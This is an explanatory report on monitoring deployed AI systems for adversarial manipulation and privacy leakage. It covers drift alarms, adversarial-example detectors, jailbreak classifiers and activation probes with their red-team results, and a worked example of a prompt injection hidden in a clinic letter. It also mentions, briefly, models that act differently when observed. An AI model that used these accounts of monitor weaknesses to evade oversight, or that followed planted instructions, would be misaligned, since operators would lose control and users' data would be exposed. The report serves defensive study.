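# Monitoring deployed AI systems for adversarial manipulation and privacy leakage

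## What do accuracy figures miss in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the data pipelines, software, tools and people around it. Examples include a hospital system that scores patients' risk of sepsis and a chatbot that reads a customer's email and acts on it. Monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence from the system while it runs. Engineers do this because a model that passed its tests can still go wrong in use, in ways that tend to be hard to notice. A system can stay online and return answers in the right format while the answers get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

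Accuracy, the share of a model's answers that are right, is useful for detecting many ordinary faults but much less useful for detecting two kinds of attack by outsiders. An attacker can manipulate the system into a wrong or forbidden action, or extract information about the people in its training data. Either can go on for weeks while the accuracy figure looks normal.

### The threats

Manipulation takes several forms. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong, such as a scan with a few changed pixels. A jailbreak is a request written to make a language model break its own rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from or looks up. Some attackers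 poison data to install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears.

Privacy attacks target the people whose records trained the system, without changing how the system behaves. Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, finding out that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have HIV. Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce parts of its training data. Re-identification means linking unnamed data or outputs to a particular person.

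*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference for terms of this kind. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the property that the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. Accuracy figures reflect integrity only on average, and they don't measure privacy at all.

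### Fifty cases in 100,000

Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 cases a day and gets 95% of them right on average. The daily number of errors varies by chance around 5,000. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of that number is √(100,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 69 errors, which is about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

If an attacker now slips in 50 manipulated cases and the model gets all of them wrong, the attack adds about 47 errors, since the model would have got two or three of the 50 wrong anyway. Accuracy falls from 95% to roughly 94.95%, a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations. Without any attack, accuracy falls at least that far by chance on about one day in four, so an operator who investigated every such day would spend most of the effort on chance variation. With an alarm set at the more usual three standard deviations, the same attack would have to continue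 every day for about 19 days before the average shortfall reached that threshold.

This calculation is too favorable to the operator, because it assumes that the true accuracy never changes and that the right answer to every case is known by evening. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of monitoring methods (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), notes that in practice right answers often arrive late or only for some cases. A bank may learn weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, and it may never learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. If experts check a random 1,000 of the day's 100,000 cases, they will see one manipulated case every two days on average, and the daily noise in their accuracy estimate will be about 0.7 points, ten times larger than if they checked every case.

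Accuracy gives every case the same weight, but an attacker picks the cases they can profit from. Fifty errors spread at random over a day's work may cost a bank very little, while missing fifty large fraudulent transfers could cost it far more. Leest and colleagues note that failures often sit in small regions of the input space, where overall metrics do not show them, and that operators should therefore also compute metrics for subgroups. Subgroup metrics help when a fault affects one hospital ward or one make of scanner, but they help less with manipulated cases, which may share no feature that an operator would have thought to group by.

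Membership inference does not change a model's accuracy. The attacker submits an ordinary record and studies the response, for instance how confident the model is. The model has answered as it should, so there is no error to count. In training data extraction, a language model that accurately recites a real person's address from its training data would score full marks on a test of factual correctness. Re-identification may take place entirely outside the system, after the outputs have left it.

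For language models and agents (models that take actions through software tools), accuracy is a weaker guide even to manipulation. Often there is no reference answer to compare with. Where there is one, a jailbroken reply may match it, since correct instructions for something forbidden do more harm than garbled ones. Naveed and colleagues warn that an agent's correct final answer can hide an unsafe action taken along the way. For example, an agent that has read a planted instruction might book the right flight, and so pass a check on the booking, but also forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

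Two other rates describe how well a detector finds attacks. The true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a detector in the example flags 40 of the 50 manipulated cases and 100 of the 99,950 honest ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. Neither rate depends on the classifier's accuracy. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are. To compute the true positive rate, the operator needs known attacks, and usually has to stage some.

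### Why drift alarms do not fill the gap

Since right answers arrive late, many operators watch for drift instead. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers. Leest and colleagues write the three kinds as changes in probability distributions, where X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the model's predictions and Y for the correct answers:

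| Kind of drift | What changes | Does detecting it directly require correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | No |
| Prediction drift | P(Ŷ), the mix of the model's outputs | No |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the correct answer for a given input | Yes |

A common drift alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one input variable, such as payment size, the test compares the share of cases that fall below each value on two different days. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two days' shares. With 100,000 cases a day, the customary 5% threshold is about 0.006, which two ordinary days will exceed by chance one time in twenty. The attack's fifty cases in 100,000 can change the statistic by at most 0.0005, about a twelfth of that threshold. A membership inference attack may have even less effect, because the attacker can submit ordinary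 records.

Concept drift is the kind of drift most likely to mean that a model has become wrong, but it is also the hardest to detect. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found only two that monitor it. They conclude that knowing whether a distribution has shifted is not enough to determine whether the model is still correct.

Drift alarms also go off for reasons unrelated to attackers. Leest and colleagues describe a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alarm sounds when the logs show far fewer page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case no one needs to act. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format upstream and corrupted the input. The statistic is the same in all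 three cases, and would be the same if an outsider had tampered with the logs. Engineers tell the cases apart by looking at other evidence, such as error logs and the marketing calendar. In several of the studies that Leest and colleagues draw on, practitioners complain of alert fatigue, in which badly set thresholds produce so many alarms that people start to ignore them.

Joint guidance from US and Australian security agencies and their partners (NSA, CISA, FBI and ASD, 2025) treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) distinguishes them by cause: drift comes from changes in the world, poisoning from an adversary. However, an operator cannot see the cause on a chart. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies offer gradual change as a practical sign of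 drift. This rule of thumb is unreliable, since the flash sale and the changed data format in the shop example both take effect overnight without any attacker.

Drift monitoring can still help with security. Leest and colleagues point out that checking incoming data for missing values, impossible entries or broken formats can reveal clumsy poisoning as well as honest mistakes. Tests that flag individual inputs far from the training data also catch some malicious ones. These tools work when an attack is large or looks strange, but attacks on a system in daily use may be small and look normal.

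### What operators monitor today

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed people who build and run such systems, and 77% of them reported monitoring their systems in production. For performance and drift, they relied heavily on statistical metrics and fixed thresholds, which would miss the 50 cases above. The tools they reported using for security and privacy were mostly those of general computer security: web firewalls, vulnerability scanners and systems that collect security logs. These tools can show who connected and how often, but they were not built to judge whether a well-formed request is an adversarial example.

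The most official survey of the field comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, the centre held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Their definition of monitoring is broad: any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort the practice into six categories:

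- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?)
- security (is it secure against attacks and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow laws and rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Rao and colleagues have a category for security but none for privacy. Privacy comes up mainly as a risk of monitoring itself, with workshop participants asking how they could review system logs without intruding on users. One participant came closest to asking about leaks from a model by raising whether a model trained on other data has "disclosure avoidance", a remark that Rao and colleagues classify under compliance.

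Rao and colleagues define the security category more narrowly than its name suggests, as measuring where a system is potentially vulnerable, which is not quite the same as detecting an attack under way. The only barrier they list as specific to security is deceptive behaviour by the model, meaning that it acts differently when it is being observed. That entry does not mention outside attackers. However, they discuss the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities elsewhere, among the problems common to all six categories, and they were recording what participants and papers raised, not auditing what companies do. Still, security takes up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion in their tally, which suggests that researchers write about the subject more than practitioners talk about it.

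*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, excluding language models, and found that monitoring for privacy was also scarce, with only three studies doing it. One computed a score for the risk that the model reveals who was in its training data, and the other two used machine learning to detect privacy attacks among incoming queries. The reviewers' explanation is that developers mostly build in privacy protection at the design stage. That is a good reason when the developer trained the model under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change a system's outputs. Many models have no such guarantee, and their leaks can be discovered only if somebody looks for them.

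The newer review, dated November 2026, does include language models but shows much the same gap. Naveed and colleagues list 15 properties that people monitor in production, from data quality and several kinds of drift to fairness, cost and business impact. None of the 15 is named privacy, though ten sources mention it as a difficulty in monitoring, for example when captured data is sent to an outside service. Adversarial behaviour is grouped under "safety" with harmful and policy-violating behaviour. Safety is among the most frequently monitored properties, but it includes filters for abusive language as well as detectors of attacks, so the figure does not measure how many operators look for attackers. The review also left out methods that their inventors had tried only on benchmarks, so its counts cover what has reached practice and may well miss detectors that exist in laboratories.

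There is little evidence that the monitoring approaches and tools now in use work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites. For example, the vendor Coralogix reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product. Naveed and colleagues class this as a claim, not an evaluation, since a customer count does not show how many faults the product caught, let alone how many attacks.

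## Can a manipulated request be recognised when it arrives?

An operator can score each input as it arrives and flag or block those that score too high, as well as watching accuracy and drift, which can miss a small attack. The right score depends on the model. For an image classifier or a fraud model, it should show whether someone has altered the input to change the answer. A jailbreak of a language model may be fluent, ordinary text, so there the score should show whether the input leads to forbidden content.

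### Simplifying the input and asking again

A photograph with 256 levels in each colour channel contains far more detail than a model needs to recognise a cat, which leaves room for an attacker to make tiny adversarial changes. Xu and colleagues' *Feature Squeezing* (2017) detects such changes by simplifying, or "squeezing", a copy of the input, running the model on both versions and comparing the answers. Squeezing an image can mean reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing it, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. An unaltered picture of a cat still looks like a cat afterwards, but squeezing tends to destroy the small changes on which an adversarial example depends, so the model's answer shifts.

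The comparison uses the model's whole list of class probabilities. If f(x) is the list for input x, and s(x) is the squeezed copy, the score is

‖f(x) − f(s(x))‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists and lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier rates an honest image 90% malignant and 10% benign, and its squeezed copy 88% and 12%. The score is 0.04. If an attacked image gets 10% malignant before squeezing and 70% after, the score is 1.2. The operator chooses a threshold by looking at ordinary inputs, for example the score that only 5% of them exceed. Squeezers differ in which attacks they expose, so the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using several together. The detector then takes the largest of their scores.

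*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported detecting Carlini/Wagner attacks, then the strongest known, with an accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the attackers did not know about the detector, and attackers who adapt to it are much harder to catch. Even this accuracy would be too low for a busy system. If the 1.2% error rate on digits applied equally to attacked and honest inputs, then in a day with 50 attacks among 100,000 cases the detector would catch 49 and raise about 1,200 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be real attacks. At the CIFAR-10 error rate, the share would be about 0.35%.

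### Measuring distance from the training data

A second family of detectors uses the model's internal features, the list of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes from the input. Inputs of the same class tend to have features that form a cluster. An adversarial example may get the label "cat" while its features lie outside the cluster formed by cats in the training data.

Ordinary straight-line distance is a poor measure of this, because features vary by different amounts and tend to move together. Lee and colleagues' *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for both. For one layer, the confidence score of an input x is

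M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared distance from the input to class c, so the maximum comes from the nearest class, and a very negative score means the input is far from every class.

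Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One input is 2 above the class average on both features, and another is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second. Both are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for the first input and 8.9 for the second. The second is much larger because almost no training example has that combination of values.

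The operator first runs the training data through the model and computes the averages and the covariance matrix for every layer. For a new input, the detector finds the nearest class at each layer. It then shifts the input very slightly towards that class, which is meant to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs, and computes the layer's score. Finally, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) combines the layers' scores into one. The weights must be fitted on known examples, so they reflect the attacks available at the time.

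The Mahalanobis distance is still in use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies it to a language model's internal features to flag jailbreak prompts. Those features have very different variances and are strongly correlated across layers, so their covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a limited sample. The paper uses a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, to keep the matrix's inverse stable. Its adversarial prompts lay well apart from legitimate ones, and the detector also worked on other types of jailbreak. However, the prompts counted as legitimate included harmful requests in plain words. The distance shows that a prompt is unusual, which is useful evidence of tampering, but it does not show whether an ordinary-looking prompt asks for something dangerous.

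### Checking whether models agree

An operator with several separately trained models for the same task can send each input to all of them and flag any on which the models disagree. This can reveal an attack because an image tuned to fool one model may not fool the others. Feature squeezing similarly compares one model's outputs on several versions of the input.

Disagreement is a noisy signal, though. If two models are each right on 95% of honest yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of those cases. With 100,000 honest cases a day, that would be 9,500 false alarms. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes false alarms rarer but also weakens the detector. An adversarial example made for one model often works on another too, so the models agree on the wrong answer. Running a second full model also roughly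 doubles the computation required.

### Why strong claims of detection deserve suspicion

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) surveyed ten proposed detectors and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Tramèr (2021) gave a mathematical reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proving that a detector robust to changes of size ε implies a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, if computing time is unlimited. Detection had seemed easier because a detector only needs to notice that something is wrong, while a robust classifier must still give the right answer.

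The argument starts with a system that combines a classifier with a detector and either answers or rejects each input. The system is robust at distance ε around an unaltered image x if it answers correctly for x and either rejects or answers correctly for every altered version within ε of x. This system can be used to build a new classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns the original classifier's answer for that image.

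Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The search will find an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. It may stop at a different accepted image, but that image is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x. The old system either rejects an image within ε of x or classifies it correctly. Since it accepted this one, its answer is correct, and the new classifier therefore gives the right answer for z.

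This classifier is impossible to run in practice because it would have to search an astronomically large number of images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, which makes the theorem a useful check on published results. If researchers report a system that is robust in this sense for 95% of images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, their result implies that some classifier gets at least 95% of images right when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4. If the best robust classifiers are far below 95%, either the researchers have made a major advance in robust classification or their tests were too easy. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art.

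This does not prove that the 12 detectors fail, since a very slow robust classifier might exist, but weak tests are the more likely explanation. The theorem also applies only to claims about every possible change up to a given size. A vendor who says that a detector caught 98% of a fixed list of known attacks is making a much weaker claim, which may well be true. An operator should ask which of these two claims a detection rate supports.

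Jailbreaks mostly fall outside the theorem. It requires a way to measure how far an attacker has changed a request and a limit on that distance, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request. The defender does have one advantage, because a forbidden answer has recognisable content that a detector can look for without having to find traces of tampering.

### Classifiers around a language model

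The most thoroughly documented detectors of this kind come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two additional models that work alongside the one that answers users. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of which content is harmful and which is permissible. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data. They also used large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

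That first system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computation required, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built its successor. They also found a structural weakness in it, because some exchanges look harmless if one reads only the request or only the reply but are clearly harmful if one reads both. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then evaluates each part of the reply in the context of the whole conversation.

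To compare systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them. Each attacker tried to find one strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They reported these results for four successive designs:

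| Design | Computing cost of safeguards (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

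The first row is a later implementation of the 2025 design, with a refusal rate of 0.073%. The often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore overstates the new architecture's effect, since most of the improvement came before it. The final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first design's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for the two-stage cascade is somewhat better. Attackers found five vulnerabilities, compared with about 11 expected at the first design's rate, and a count that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The comparisons are also imperfect because the designs protected different Claude models,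 and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

The attacks that got all eight questions answered show the same pattern. Attackers found four against the first design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final design in roughly 1,700 hours. They also found none against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no such attack in one programme is therefore weaker evidence of security than it may seem.

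### How a cascade saves money

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first check can afford many false alarms, because an alarm at that stage leads only to a second look. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction q of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that, so further savings had to come from there.

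Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first classifier with a probe. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word), and uses them to choose what to write next. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

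z = w·a + b, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, z the raw score and p the estimated probability of harm. The main model has already done the expensive work of understanding the text. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. An earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

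The first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is about 0.055 of the second classifier's. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the measured saving. If the 2025 system's 23% is a fair estimate for the first row of the table, the final design adds somewhat less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Such a probe is harder to train than a classifier for finished texts, because it must score every token while the training labels say only whether the whole exchange is harmful. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the score over 16 tokens and gave each position a training weight that grows exponentially with that average. Positions with low scores then hardly count,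 so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single alarm is enough to stop a reply in live use. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

In the final design, an exchange that the probe flags goes to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

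z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier helps because they make different mistakes. The probe's scores were less strongly correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all had learned from similar data. Agreement checks between image models rely on the same reasoning, but they treat disagreement as an alarm, while here the operator averages the scores.

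A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage misses. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The operator therefore has to set the first stage's threshold low.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05% in December 2025 by running the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, where an operator records a system's verdicts without enforcing them. At that rate, the system would have refused 500 of every million requests. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged requests were real attacks, so 500 is the upper limit on wrong refusals. If, say, one request in 100,000 was a real attack, then at most 10 of those 500 refusals were justified, a precision of at most 2%. That may be tolerable for users, since very few ever meet a wrong refusal, but it would be less so for an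 investigator who has to read the flagged cases.

### Probes on very long requests

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's reply.

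Kramár and colleagues' main finding is that simple probes can fail on long prompts. One kind of probe scores each token and takes the average. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in a prompt with 900,000 tokens of program code, it makes up one nine-thousandth of that average. Such a probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score of any single token catches these attacks but causes false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for one token to score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that the researchers selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and uses the highest window average. They trained it only on short prompts. Training directly on long ones gave similar results at 22 times the training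 cost.

They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier:

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests, very long | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks detected** | | |
| Short attacks | 91% | 91% |
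| Attacks in very long prompts | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 74% | 86% |
| Known jailbreaks | 98% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks newly written by an AI model | 58% | 79% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, and on several rows it does as well or better. The last row is the most worrying for an operator, because a live system will face new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The false positive rates would also be a problem if the probe acted alone. At 0.7%, it would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary coding requests.

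They therefore also use a cascade, but with two thresholds. The system accepts a request when the probe's score is very low, flags it when the score is very high, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. The best combination consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests and had a lower overall error than either detector alone. Overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Another setting still had a lower overall error than Flash, at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

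### The newest figures

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The researchers divided conversations between users and agents into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label over a million of them. Earlier researchers had usually labelled whole conversations or turns. The probe also keeps a running memory, so the score at each token depends on what came before. This lets it flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refuses.

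The probe's performance depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. With a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless conversations in the calibration data, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. With a limit of 1%, it detected 65.0%. Kimi K3, a general language model used as a classifier, detected 72.7% and 27.7% at the same limits. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the same kind of data and labels as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On isolated requests from an outside benchmark, the language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own classifier, which reads its policy each time.

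The false positive rate also varied with the traffic. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, so an operator cannot rely on a rate measured elsewhere. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already been tried on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded, and with it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures apply only to recorded attacks. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced the model's output by 0.6%. Running it on one of the processors already in use reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, with 64 simultaneous users.

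Companies give fewer numbers for their flagship products. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Natural20's newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* reports Anthropic's statement that the highest-risk classifiers hand over to a less powerful Claude model in less than 5% of cases. That ceiling is 100 times the earlier system's 0.05%. Anthropic can accept more false alarms because the topics are much broader and an answer from a weaker model is better for the user than a refusal.

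Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the model, that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, another current model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, also lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives". None of these statements includes a detection rate.

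OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its next model, Astra, itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' training, not a detector, but the higher refusal rate leaves a detector fewer of these requests to catch, 8.5% instead of 41%. OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

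Since June 2026, Anthropic has used one more check, which runs after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures are based on comparison with another classifier, so they leave out attacks that both miss. The check cannot stop the reply it assesses, but Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods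 had not identified.

All these classifiers and probes look for harmful content, but some manipulated requests contain none. An instruction hidden in an email may only be for an agent to forward a message, and a series of queries designed to extract information about training data may consist entirely of ordinary questions.

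## How can hidden instructions in documents and web pages be detected?

In a prompt injection, the person using the system has usually done nothing wrong. For example, a doctor may ask an assistant to summarise a letter in which someone else has planted an instruction. A detector that checks only the doctor's request will miss the attack because the request is harmless, and suspending the doctor's account would punish the victim. The attacker may never have connected to the system, in which case the access log has no record of them. The planted text can also sit in a mailbox or on a web page for weeks before an assistant reads it.

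### Instructions and data in one stream

The name "prompt injection" suggests SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text only as data.

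In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because a language model has no equivalent of the blanks. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer's part of the sequence, but can't guarantee that it will. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

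The operator of a language model must assume that some prompt injections will work, because there is no equivalent of the parameterised queries that largely prevent SQL injection. Google's security team takes the same view of its own office software. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

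### A referral letter passes four checks

Suppose a clinic's assistant can read incoming letters, look up patients and send email. A doctor asks it to summarise a referral letter, in which someone has hidden an instruction to send out the clinic's patient list. The assistant writes an accurate summary, so the doctor notices nothing, and then tries to carry out the instruction. A good log would offer four chances to catch it:

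| Time | Event | Check | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The assistant opens the letter | Scan of retrieved text | A paragraph that is invisible on the page addresses an AI system |
| 10:02:01 | The letter's text reaches the model | Label of origin | Text from an outside sender contains an email address that the doctor never mentioned |
| 10:02:09 | The assistant requests the patient list | Comparison with the task | Summarising one letter does not require the list |
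| 10:02:11 | The assistant tries to send an email | Check on outgoing data | Hundreds of patient records are about to go to an unknown recipient |

### Scanning what the system reads

A scanner examines each letter or web page before the model acts on it. It can use a classifier or probe, like those that check users' requests, trained to recognise text that tries to direct an AI system. In a clinic, wording alone is an unreliable clue because genuine referral letters are full of instructions, such as to repeat a blood test in two weeks. A difference between what the file contains and what a person would see on the page is a better clue, though still imperfect, since ordinary files also contain invisible notes and formatting data.

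Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested such scans on the open web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, having ruled out machine-learning detectors as too expensive at that scale. The phrases appeared on 20,350 pages. Using automatic grouping and manual inspection, the researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The false alarms included tutorials, program code and news articles about prompt injection.

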